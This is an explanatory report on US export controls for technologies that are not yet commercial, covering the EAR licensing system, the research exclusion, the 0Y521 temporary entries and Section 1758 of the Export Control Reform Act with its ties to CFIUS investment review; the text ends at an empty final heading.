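# Export controls on technologies before commercialization: Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act and the 2024 quantum and gate-all-around rules

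## What is an export control, and what changes when a technology has no market yet?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or information to certain foreign countries or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers most of the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR can cover both an infrared camera and the instructions for making one.

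Most export controls cover products that are already on sale. In Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to also identify and control "emerging and foundational" technologies, some of which are still largely confined to the laboratory. In September 2024, BIS placed controls on quantum computers and on the know-how for gate-all-around field-effect transistors (GAAFETs), in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. Both controls use the ordinary licensing system, and much of the difficulty of controlling a technology early comes from applying that system to something that is not yet a product.

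### From an item to a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of the items it controls by description. The list has ten categories, among them electronics (category 3) and computers (category 4), and each category has the same five groups, lettered A to E. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and *Part 738* explains how to read one. In 4A906, the entry for quantum computers, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. The 9 after the letter puts the entry in a range that BIS uses for controls it shares with a group of like-minded countries, and the last digit is a serial number. In an older entry such as 3A001, which covers certain electronic items, the 0 after the letter means BIS controls the item for national security reasons.

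Exporters normally classify their own items by comparing them with the entries on the Commerce Control List. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is labeled EAR99, as the eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List* explains. Exporters can usually export EAR99 items without a license, although rules about particular buyers and uses can still prevent an export. A new technology that no entry describes starts out as EAR99.

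The exporter next checks the destination against the Country Chart, a table with a row for every country. Each entry gives one or more reasons for control, and each reason normally corresponds to a column of the chart. An X where the row and column meet means that the exporter needs a license, unless a standing exemption, called a license exception, applies. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter wants to send an imaginary item worth $10,000 to Chad. The item's entry lists national security, nuclear nonproliferation and anti-terrorism as reasons for control, but nuclear nonproliferation covers only a part of the entry that does not describe this item. Of the other two reasons, Chad's row has an X only under national security, so the exporter needs a license unless an exception applies. An exception for low-value shipments does not apply, because its limit for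 this entry is $5,000. A second exception is available for the entry, but the exporter must check whether the shipment meets its conditions.

Which destinations require a license depends on the item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742*, an item in national security column 1 needs a license for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, while column 2 exempts a few dozen countries. The 2024 entries on quantum computing and GAAFETs do not use these columns. They refer to a separate paragraph that requires a license for every destination, and License Exception IEC then lifts the requirement for countries that have adopted equivalent controls.

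### How BIS reviews an application

When BIS reviews a license application, it weighs the kinds and quantities of items in the shipment, their military and civilian uses, whether the buyer could get something comparable elsewhere without restriction, and who will use the items and for what purpose. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless something about the deal counts against it. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the license unless the applicant gives it a reason not to, which is possible but hard. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. If two policies fit the same application, BIS applies the stricter one.

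For the 2024 items, the default depends on the destination's Country Group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists the members of each group. Groups A:5 and A:6 have no official title.

| Country Group | Who is in it | Default for the 2024 items |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international control regime, except Malta, Russia and Ukraine | Approval |
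| A:5 | Close allies with the widest access to license exceptions, such as Germany and Japan | Approval |
| A:6 | Other partners with narrower access, such as Israel and Singapore | Approval |
| D:1 | Countries of national security concern, such as China and Russia | Denial |
| D:5 | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iran and, again, China | Denial |
| None of these | Thailand, for example | Case by case |

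The China row is stricter than the usual policy for China. For ordinary items controlled for national security, the Bureau of Industry and Security has a general policy of approving exports to civilian users in China for civilian purposes, and presumes denial when the item would make a material contribution to weapons systems. For the 2024 items, it presumes denial for all buyers in China, including civilian ones. That makes some sense for an immature technology. If nobody knows yet what a device will be good for, a buyer's statement that the use is civilian is weak evidence, and the destination is the only solid fact on the application.

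### Alone, in a group, or by consensus

A control works better if other countries with the same technology apply it too. The United States applies a unilateral control by itself. BIS can adopt one quickly, but a foreign supplier can then make the sale that a US company lost. Many unilateral entries on the Commerce Control List have two 9s after the letter, as in 2B991. For a multilateral control, all members of an international regime agree to the control. For a plurilateral control, a smaller group of countries agrees to adopt matching rules outside any regime.

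The most important regime for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to its *About Us*, it has 42 member states, including Russia, and takes all decisions by consensus at a plenary that normally meets once a year, usually in December. Its predecessor was COCOM, a Cold War committee of 17 states whose controls had an East-West focus. The members wound up COCOM in March 1994. The new arrangement began work in 1996 with Russia as a founding member, and it is formally "not directed against any state or group of states". Russia can therefore veto additions to the common list, even though many members now direct their controls against it.

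Members agree on what belongs on the lists, but each decides for itself whether to grant a license. The commitments are politically binding, in the WTO's summary, and take legal effect only through each country's own law. Putting them into law takes time. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission updated the EU's list in September 2026 to match decisions that Wassenaar and two other regimes had taken in 2025. This delay hardly matters for a machine tool with a twenty-year commercial life, but in a field where the best device of one year is obsolete the next, an entry may be out of date before the last member has put it into law.

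### Devices, tools and know-how

The letter in an ECCN, from A to E, shows what type of item is controlled. Group A is finished equipment and components, B is the equipment used to test and produce them, C is materials, D is software and E is "technology". Quantum computing has entries in all five groups. The GAAFET entry, 3E905, is in group E, so it covers knowledge of how to develop or produce the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also base controls on more than the item itself. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

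In the EAR, "technology" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technologies* defines it as information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. A drawing or a process recipe qualifies, and an engineer's explanation at a whiteboard can too. Know-how required for a controlled product stays controlled even when someone uses it to make a lesser product.

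Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In one of the Bureau's examples, an Indian citizen who later becomes a British citizen is treated as British, even after keeping the Indian passport. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or naturalized citizens, according to the Bureau's *Deemed exports*. Deemed exports are most of what export control means for a laboratory that ships nothing and employs graduate students from abroad, while they are a side issue for a company that ships goods.

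### The exclusion for open research

Two exclusions narrow them considerably. The first covers published information. Once someone makes unclassified technology public without restricting further sharing, it is no longer subject to the EAR, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for files that produce firearms. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* extends this to manuscripts intended for publication, so an author can send a draft to a foreign co-author, a journal editor or researchers doing fundamental research.

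The other exclusion covers unpublished results of fundamental research. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, these results are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may still review a paper briefly to protect a patent filing or to keep its own secrets out of it. The exclusion applies whether or not a journal accepts the work, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

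The exclusion covers only information and software, so a laboratory that wants to mail a prototype abroad has to classify it like any other exporter. It applies only to the results of research. If a chip company lends a professor its secret process so that the work can begin, that process remains controlled. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) warns its staff that a laboratory also loses the exclusion if it lets a sponsor decide what it may publish or accepts limits on the citizenship of its team.

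The policy behind it dates from the Reagan administration. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson studied how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. It concluded that the losses were significant but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to them. The White House acted on this conclusion in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government was to use classification where national security required control of federally funded research. Agencies had to decide before awarding a grant whether to classify the work, and if they did not, they were to leave the results unrestricted.

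Scientists had been arguing over the question since a 1976 Defense Department advisory report. The *Physics Today* editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive ends with an exception for whatever "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide, so it never bound Congress.

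### One recipe, two owners

Suppose a US university laboratory and a start-up have each worked out the same unpublished recipe for a step in making GAAFETs, and each wants to share it with a foreign colleague.

The laboratory plans to put the recipe in a paper and has accepted no restrictions. The recipe is therefore not subject to the EAR. The professor can email it to a collaborator in Munich, Bangkok or Beijing, or teach it to a Chinese doctoral student down the hall, and needs no license for the information under 3E905. (BIS has separate rules on certain activities of US persons, which can still matter for some recipients.)

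The start-up plans to keep the recipe secret, because the recipe is what its investors paid for. Keeping it secret makes the recipe subject to the EAR, and the start-up has to treat it as 3E905 technology. Sending it to Munich requires a license unless an exception applies. BIS would presume approval for Munich, decide case by case for Bangkok, and presume denial for Beijing. A German engineer in the start-up's California office can see the recipe without a license, because BIS limits the deemed-export requirement for this entry to people from D:1 and D:5 countries. The start-up needs authorization to show it to a Chinese engineer without a green card, as if it were sending the recipe to China.

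The physics and any military value are the same in both cases, which differ only in the intention to publish. That intention can change if the professor decides to found a company and withholds the details that make the process work. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, reminds its members that they can no longer safely assume the exclusion applies once research moves into proprietary development or commercialization. Even when a laboratory publishes its results, its papers often omit fine details of the process, and it has a weak claim to the exclusion for any details it never intends to publish.

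### Why timing is hard

Licensing officials learn from transactions, and a technology without a market produces few. There may be no shipments to inspect or customers to check, only visits, hires and joint projects, many of which the research exclusion places outside BIS's authority.

An entry for a technology with no market is also hard to write. For one type of infrared camera, BIS can vary the license requirement at thresholds of 111,000 detector elements and 60 frames per second, because manufacturers and buyers agree that those measures describe a camera. Researchers working on a new kind of device may not yet agree on what to measure. A threshold on the wrong quantity can burden harmless experiments and fail to cover the design that eventually matters.

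A control is also harder to justify before the technology has a market. National security controls are for items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of the United States. Officials can justify controlling a missile component by its existing military use, but for a laboratory device they have to forecast both that it will work and that an army will want it.

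A wrong forecast harms the people doing the research. When BIS began asking about emerging technologies in 2018, Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, told Axios that taking on controlled work could deter top foreign students from applying to a university. Businesses feared losing a vital source of research, according to Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018). In the same article, Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made the opposing case that China was acquiring technology legally as well as illegally, often through gaps in existing US law.

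The best argument for controlling a technology early is that know-how can't be taken back. A government that regrets allowing the sale of a machine can still block spare parts, servicing and the next model. But an engineer who has learned a manufacturing process needs nothing more from the seller and can teach it to others. By the time a technology has a market, a settled performance measure and a proven military use, too many people may have the knowledge for a license requirement to have much effect.

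Experts disagree about how much weight this deserves at the university stage. The Corson panel's finding is reassuring, but it is more than forty years old and concerned the Soviet Union, which had far fewer scientific ties to the United States than China has. The 1985 directive itself warned that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked more closely together. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sees support for the policy starting to weaken over the past five years, as officials question whether open research is still the strategic advantage the directive assumed it was.

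The argument from irreversibility is strong only when a few American firms know something that foreign laboratories don't. If laboratories abroad already have the same knowledge, or can read it in a journal, the control withholds nothing, and American researchers still lose colleagues and customers. Officials who want to act early therefore need to find out who else has the technology before any sales figures exist.

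## How did the United States list research-stage technologies before 2018?

Before 2018, the US government made two main attempts to single out sensitive technologies that its control lists did not yet cover. The Defense Department began publishing the Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980, but the catalogue grew very large and licensing officials hardly used it. In 2012, BIS created the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary entries on the Commerce Control List. These entries had immediate legal force, but BIS wrote only a handful, and most seem to have lapsed without a permanent control to replace them.

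### The Bucy report

The catalogue goes back to the 1976 advisory report that started the argument over open science. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, wrote the report under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The task force had four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices. Most of their members came from industry, including Gordon Moore of Intel.

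In the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), all four subcommittees concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than products. A country rarely learns how to make a machine by buying one and taking it apart, but it learns nearly everything from buying a complete factory with engineers to teach its staff. The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how much know-how they passed on, with ready-to-run factories at the top and trade exhibits at the bottom. It complained that the export office gave all 17 equal attention. The office received more than 200 license applications a day, and most of the effort went into product sales that taught the buyer little.

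The task force wanted officials to shorten the product lists drastically and concentrate on three kinds of export:

- detailed instructions for designing and manufacturing things
- "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes a production line
- products that come with sophisticated training in their operation or maintenance

The task force distinguished two kinds of progress in new technology. Evolutionary advances are small improvements that come from daily practice. Rivals on the same path will make them too, so a control only delays them, and officials should compare what a buyer would gain now with what it would soon develop alone. Revolutionary advances are major departures from current practice. The task force wanted to deny these to everyone except certain members of COCOM, the Western export control group. It thought they were also easier to protect, because at first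 only a few people understand them, and those people know their value.

It also warned that revolutionary advances "are not predictable" and come most often in a technology's early years. Early controls are therefore potentially most useful when officials have little warning. Although people often cite the Bucy report in favor of controlling technology early, it gave research a fairly low priority. The subcommittees thought that applied research and development contributed much less to a country's military strength than manufacturing know-how.

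The task force did not try to identify every technology that deserved the strongest protection, although its charter called for this. It studied its four industries, said that further studies would not change its basic findings, and left the Defense Department to examine the other fields.

### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

Congress took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The act required the Secretary of Defense to develop a list of militarily critical technologies and repeated the task force's three categories almost word for word. The list had to be specific enough to guide licensing officials, and the act provided for adding its items to the Commerce Department's control list.

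Working groups of specialists from government, industry and universities drew up the entries field by field. They had reason to make the list long, because an expert who left out a technology that later proved important might be blamed, while an unnecessary entry had no consequences for the group. Bucy's task force had asked for short lists, but the list that resulted from its advice was a classified document of several hundred pages by the early 1980s.

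An entry in the catalogue did not oblige anyone to get a license unless the Commerce Department also wrote a control. A control needs a description that an exporter can compare with a particular product. A phrase such as "advanced composites" is too broad for that, though it might be fine in a survey of important fields.

The Defense Department's wider approach to export controls also drew criticism in the 1980s. Steve Gould, a consultant to a National Academy of Sciences panel on the subject, said in *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* that the panel considered many of the controls the department was attempting impractical. He also regretted that nobody had set a time limit for lifting controls on technologies the Soviet Union could already get elsewhere, and said the department "has really sat on that process".

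In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Defense Department updated the catalogue and who used it. The audit also covered a companion, the Developing Science and Technologies List, for technologies at an earlier stage. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found that the lists rarely informed decisions on export controls and other policies. The department was supposed to update them every four years but had let them become largely outdated, and it noted that industry experts took part only as volunteers. According to FreightWaves' *GAO*, a trade press report on the audit, export control officials at the Defense and Commerce departments found the lists "too broad, difficult to use, and out of date". The Air Force had told its staff not to use the catalogue.

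The Defense Department then tried to repair the list by asking users what they needed, adding a search engine and updating every section at least once. But by 2013, when GAO reviewed the list again, the updates had stopped and it was out of date. According to DefenceTalk's *DOD Assessment Needed to Determine Requirement for Critical Technologies List*, the department had taken the public version offline and labeled the restricted version as for information only. The compendium of emerging technologies was even more outdated, with two sections that had not been updated since 1999. Export control officials were not using the main list for export decisions, its original purpose. GAO recommended that the department seek relief from its duty to produce the list if it concluded that the list was not the best solution, and the department agreed.

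The audits examined how the list was maintained and used, so they don't show whether the experts had picked the right technologies. Some entries may have been very good predictions, but a licensing officer would have had to find them among hundreds of pages that were years out of date and gave little indication of which entries mattered most.

### The 0Y521 series

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed the 0Y521 series for a narrower problem. Officials sometimes learn of an item they want to control but find that no entry describes it. Writing a permanent entry and persuading other countries to adopt it can take years, and in the meantime the item remains EAR99. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) created the series as a temporary place for such items and named emerging technologies as an example. BIS called it "an empty box to be filled".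 The Y stands for any of the five group letters, as in 0D521 for software.

To list an item in this category, BIS must find that it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. The Defense and State departments must agree. BIS then publishes a description of the item, and the license requirement applies from that day. BIS gives no advance notice, because exporters could use the time to rush shipments out. The requirement covers every country except Canada, and BIS reviews license applications case by case. The standard exemption covers only shipments by or to the US government. A company cannot appeal the classification.

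The entry lasts one year, during which the government is supposed to propose a control to the relevant international regime or decide on some other classification. BIS can renew the entry for a second and a third year, but only if the United States has submitted a proposal to a regime. After that, BIS can extend the entry only if the Under Secretary who heads the bureau finds that an extension serves national security or foreign policy. If BIS neither renews the entry nor makes it permanent, the item automatically becomes EAR99.

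Some companies and institutions that commented on the plan thought three years was too long for a temporary control. BIS replied that three years might sometimes be too short for international negotiations, so it added the power to extend further. Another commenter worried about university work, and BIS answered that the results of fundamental research would stay outside the EAR.

An 0Y521 entry expires unless officials act to keep it, so they have to reconsider it at least once a year. This is the biggest difference from the Pentagon's catalogue, where entries stayed until somebody removed them.

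### How BIS used it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used the series at least five times. Its table of entries, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still lists two whose expiry dates have passed.

| Item | Listed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors for airborne biological agents | March 2013 | Lapsed in March 2014 |
| Software and know-how for developing folding aircraft wings | July 2014 | Permanent entries in May 2015 |
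| XBS Epoxy, a material that hides components from X-ray and terahertz imaging | November 2015 | Expiry date of November 2016, with no renewal shown |
| Reactor targets for making tritium, and related know-how | August 2016 | Permanent entry in April 2018 |
| Software for training a neural network to analyze geospatial imagery | January 2020 | Two renewals, then an expiry date of January 2023 |

The sensor entry was specific. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) covered only sensors that could detect six agents, including anthrax, ricin and the plague bacterium, and give a result within three minutes. The sensors also had to collect their own air samples, contain antibodies and use bioluminescence, light produced by a biochemical reaction. The United States proposed a control to the Australia Group, a regime for exports that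 could contribute to chemical and biological weapons. BIS's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2014) records that the group declined and BIS let the entry expire. One commenter had warned of "chilling effects toward academic research", but BIS called the comment moot because the control was gone.

The folding-wing entry worked as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had intended. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) placed the software and know-how in the series while the United States sought a listing from the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations to Add XBS Epoxy System* (2015), Wassenaar agreed at its 2014 plenary, and the permanent entries took effect less than eleven months after the temporary ones.

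The tritium entry covered lithium targets placed in a nuclear reactor to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the regime for nuclear exports, adopted the US proposal in June 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security then added a permanent entry in *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018).

Both successes concerned old technologies. Navies flew aircraft with folding wings before the Second World War, and the United States has made tritium in reactors for more than half a century. The particular designs may have been new, but nobody had to forecast their uses. BIS had found gaps in the lists, and other governments could easily see why the gaps mattered. The sensors and the imagery software were closer to what people usually mean by emerging technology, and neither got a permanent entry. Five cases are too few to establish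 a rule, but they suggest 0Y521 worked better for filling gaps in the lists than for anticipating new fields.

### The 2020 control on geospatial software

In the fifth entry, issued on January 6, 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) controlled AI software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition system that learns from examples. The control applied only if the network automatically analyzed geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs, or point clouds, which are sets of measured points that map a surface in three dimensions. An intelligence agency could use such a network to find vehicles of a certain type in thousands of photographs.

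The entry applied only to software that met four further conditions. The program had to:

1. offer a graphical interface in which a user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to create examples of what the network should and shouldn't find;
2. adjust the examples of the target object to a standard scale, color and rotation;
3. train the network on the examples;
4. find objects in new imagery by matching their rotational pattern with that of the examples.

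The entry covered only programs that met all four conditions, so it excluded a program that did the same work from typed commands instead of a graphical interface. It also excluded programs that used a different kind of network. For example, it did not cover software for training a vision transformer, an image-recognition network that Google researchers published in October 2020 and that does not depend on convolution. BIS also left the know-how group, 0E521, empty, so the knowledge needed to write a listed program had no matching entry, although Bucy's task force had considered know-how the thing most worth protecting. BIS may have seen little point in adding one, since researchers had already published so much about convolutional networks.

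The narrow wording spared most companies and laboratories working on image recognition. It also kept the rule separate from the much wider effort Congress had ordered in 2018. The law firm Akin Gump's alert *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) stressed that the rule was not a control under the 2018 act, although BIS was studying AI under that act.

BIS renewed the entry in January 2021, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021) reported. A year later, BIS renewed it again until January 6, 2023. The rules of the series required a US proposal to an international regime for these renewals, but no permanent entry followed. The control could continue after that date in 2023 only if the Under Secretary made a finding, and the table shows no further extension. The software is therefore now EAR99 under the terms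 of the series.

### Why precision came late

To keep its catalogue useful, the Defense Department had to stay current in every important field and rank what it found. It could not keep its knowledge current, and the size of the list made ranking harder. To add an item to the 0Y521 series, BIS had to understand only that item well, and the control could take effect the day BIS published the rule. But BIS had no systematic way to find items to add, so officials depended on what their own staff, other agencies and industry advisers happened to bring to them.

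The temporary entries could also be precise because the items were mature. BIS could list the antibodies in a sensor or the functions of a graphical interface only because developers had already settled on a design. In a young field, where the design is still undecided, a description broad enough to cover every candidate would have the same problem as the catalogue, and unlike the catalogue, every entry would carry a license requirement.

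## What does Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act require?

Section 1758 requires the government to keep looking for new technologies that are essential to national security and to control the export of those it finds. BIS already had the power to write such controls, for example through the 0Y521 series, but had no legal duty to search for technologies to control. The section became law on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense bill. It grew out of a debate about foreign investment, which explains several provisions that seem odd in an export control law.

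### The bargain over foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. The president can suspend or prohibit a deal on its recommendation (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2017 Senator John Cornyn of Texas introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) to widen the committee's powers. Hanke (2021), who worked on the bill as a Senate aide, told a congressional commission that the bill's sponsors saw two gaps.

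One gap was the overseas joint venture. An American company could teach a Chinese partner how to manufacture something without selling any part of itself, so CFIUS had nothing to review. The know-how often concerned older products, such as earlier generations of semiconductors, that the Commerce Department no longer controlled. The other gap was the minority stake in a start-up, which can give an investor access to technical secrets without control of the company. A January 2018 Defense Department study found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of all venture deals from 2015 to 2017.

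Congress gave CFIUS power over some minority stakes but not over the joint ventures. Covington (2018) reported that by May 2018 a Senate draft had replaced the joint-venture provision with a new export control process for "emerging" and "foundational" technologies. Hanke blames lobbying by companies with large operations in China, which preferred the Commerce Department because the department worried less about know-how going to China. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) gives a more practical reason. CFIUS would have had to review many harmless ventures, while a company could still have sent the same technology abroad through an ordinary sale. That is a good argument whatever the companies' motives, because an export control applies to a technology in any kind of deal.

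The House won a second change late in the negotiations. The Senate's bill would have let CFIUS decide which additional technologies were sensitive enough to justify a review. House negotiators moved that decision to the Commerce Department, so CFIUS now depends on export control officials for part of its jurisdiction.

### What qualifies

The text of Section 1758 is in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, and PolicyRisk's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies* shows the same wording in April 2026. The section requires the president to run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and other agencies as needed. A technology must pass a two-part test.

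First, the technology must be "essential to the national security of the United States". Akin Gump takes this to rule out controls that merely protect an American industry from competition. The line is blurry, though, because the 2018 act is the first export control statute to treat economic security as an element of national security, as *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) notes. Wolf (2021), a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department and a co-author of the Akin Gump alert, thinks the lack of a clear definition causes practical problems. Experts who want to control missiles can start with a missile and list the parts and know-how it needs, but they have no such starting point if the concern is China's technological strength in general.

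Second, the technology must not already be a "critical technology" under the first five headings of the CFIUS law. These cover munitions, nuclear items, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the more strictly controlled entries on the Commerce Control List. An item that BIS lists only for a lesser reason, such as anti-terrorism, is still eligible, and in 2020 BIS asked the public about such items. Akin Gump describes the condition more broadly than the text does, as excluding anything already on an export control list.

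Congress defined neither "emerging" nor "foundational". According to Hanke, the sponsors used "foundational" for mature technologies that a joint venture might transfer and "emerging" for the work of start-ups. The distinction has no legal effect, since both kinds go through the same process and face the same controls. It also proved hard to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) proposed to control four marine toxins that are natural and presumably very old, but that new methods make much easier to isolate and purify. The Bureau declined to choose between the two labels and said it would use "Section 1758 technology" instead.

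### What officials must consult and weigh

Officials must draw on public information, classified information, advice from BIS's technical committees, and what CFIUS has learned from reviewing deals. CFIUS's information is especially useful for a technology with no market, because a foreign investor's offer to buy a share of the company developing it shows that someone abroad wants the technology.

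The officials must then take three effects into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- what a control might do to its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread to other countries

None of these is a veto. BIS may control something that foreign laboratories already have, as long as it has considered the point.

The evidence on harm to American development comes mostly from mature products. Pelter (2021), then acting head of BIS, cited commercial satellites, which the United States began to treat as munitions in 1999 while other countries kept them under looser rules. The American share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, though other changes in the industry may explain part of the fall. One company told BIS that its customers in allied countries did everything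 they could to avoid the American rules, and called itself "the supplier of last choice." A laboratory technology has no sales to lose, so the corresponding harm would be lost investors, collaborators and staff, which is harder to measure.

The process must also include a period for public notice and comment, but the section doesn't set its length or the stage at which it must occur. In September 2022, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave the public 45 days to comment on automated peptide synthesizers, machines that build short chains of amino acids and could help someone make toxins. Akin Gump advised companies to be specific in such comments. Officials can check the name of a foreign supplier with its brochure attached, but they can do little with a claim that a technology is "widely available" abroad.

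### The control and its exceptions

Once officials have identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce must establish "appropriate controls" on it. These must at least require a license for every country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran. BIS chooses which other countries the controls cover after considering existing lists of restricted destinations and the technology's likely uses and users.

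BIS can also impose interim controls, for example by informing a particular company that it needs a license. Akin Gump thinks this comes close to the power that FIRRMA's sponsors wanted for CFIUS, because BIS can stop one worrying transfer without restricting everyone else. It is less clear how quickly BIS could do so, because the section allows interim controls on technology that officials have identified, and the identification process has to include public comment.

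Some exports are off limits to the section altogether. BIS may not use it to control certain informational materials, such as books and films, or anything that another law forbids it to regulate. It may also write exceptions of its own. Finally, Congress named five kinds of transaction for which BIS doesn't have to require a license:

- selling a finished item, with its associated technology, that the company generally offers to its customers
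- selling a product together with integration services that the company generally offers
- supplying equipment and the knowledge to operate it, if the recipient couldn't use the equipment to produce critical technologies
- buying goods or manufacturing services from a foreign supplier that has no right to use the American technology for anything else
- contributing to an industry standard

A chip designer that sends its plans to a foreign factory could fall under the fourth exception if the factory may use the plans only to fill the designer's orders. The exceptions reflect the fight over joint ventures, in which Congress was worried about deals that teach a foreign partner to produce something, and companies wanted to keep their ordinary trade free of the controls. BIS may still require licenses for these transactions.

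License applications also get closer scrutiny. BIS may make a joint venture disclose who holds significant stakes in its foreign partners, and it must consider any threat information from the Director of National Intelligence. If agencies disagree about an application, it needs approval from a majority of them, according to Fergusson and colleagues. Previously, the Commerce Department could cast the deciding vote for approval over the Defense Department's objections.

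### Other countries and Congress

The Secretary of State must propose each identified technology to the relevant multilateral regime. If the regime has not added it within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine" whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral control. Unlike the 0Y521 rules, the section contains no automatic expiry, although Hanke describes unilateral controls under it as limited to three years. It also doesn't specify what happens to a control if the agency head makes no determination. The three years start with the Secretary's proposal, for which the section sets no deadline.

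The Commerce Department must report to CFIUS and eight committees of Congress at least every 180 days on its actions under the section. The reports are the main form of pressure on the department. Congress set no deadline for the first control, no minimum number of controls and no penalty for a report with little in it.

### A start-up takes foreign money

Suppose a California start-up has built a prototype of a new kind of processor that no entry on the Commerce Control List describes. A Chinese state-owned company offers to buy 10 percent of the voting shares and wants a board seat. The start-up runs no critical infrastructure and holds no sensitive personal data. CFIUS can't review the deal, because the investor would not control the start-up and the processor is not a critical technology. Hanke gave nearly the same example in 2021, with a quantum computing company as the target.

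Now suppose BIS lists the processor technology under Section 1758 before the parties sign. The start-up becomes a critical technology business, and CFIUS can review a minority investment in it if the investor gets any one of the following:

- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings
- a part in major decisions about the technology

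The board seat is enough for CFIUS to review the investment. The parties must also notify CFIUS before they close the deal, because the start-up would need an export license to send its technology to the investor. Section 1758's minimum control always requires that license for China. The start-up would also need a license to show its designs to the new director.

A fund that bought the same 10 percent with none of these rights would be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. If a German fund took the board seat, CFIUS could review the deal, but the parties would have to file only if BIS had also required a license for exports to Germany. A British investor that met the Treasury's conditions would be exempt from this kind of review.

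When BIS decides which countries require an export license, it also decides which funding rounds need a government filing. The filing requirement may matter more to a start-up than the export rule does, since start-ups usually raise money years before they ship anything.

The link also places conflicting demands on BIS. An export control has to be precise, because exporters must be able to apply it and BIS wants other governments to copy it. CFIUS could use broader categories, since a review doesn't stop a deal unless officials find a problem. Hanke therefore suggested returning to the Senate's idea and letting CFIUS choose technologies for its own purposes. Kilcrease (2023), in *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, proposed a limited power to list emerging technologies for investment screening alone, and Kilcrease (2024) repeated the idea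 to the Senate Banking Committee.

It is hard to say how much CFIUS misses in the meantime. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021) cites an estimate that American AI start-ups took in just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. That total includes investors from friendly countries, and nobody knows how many of the deals a wider list would have covered.

### Who does the work

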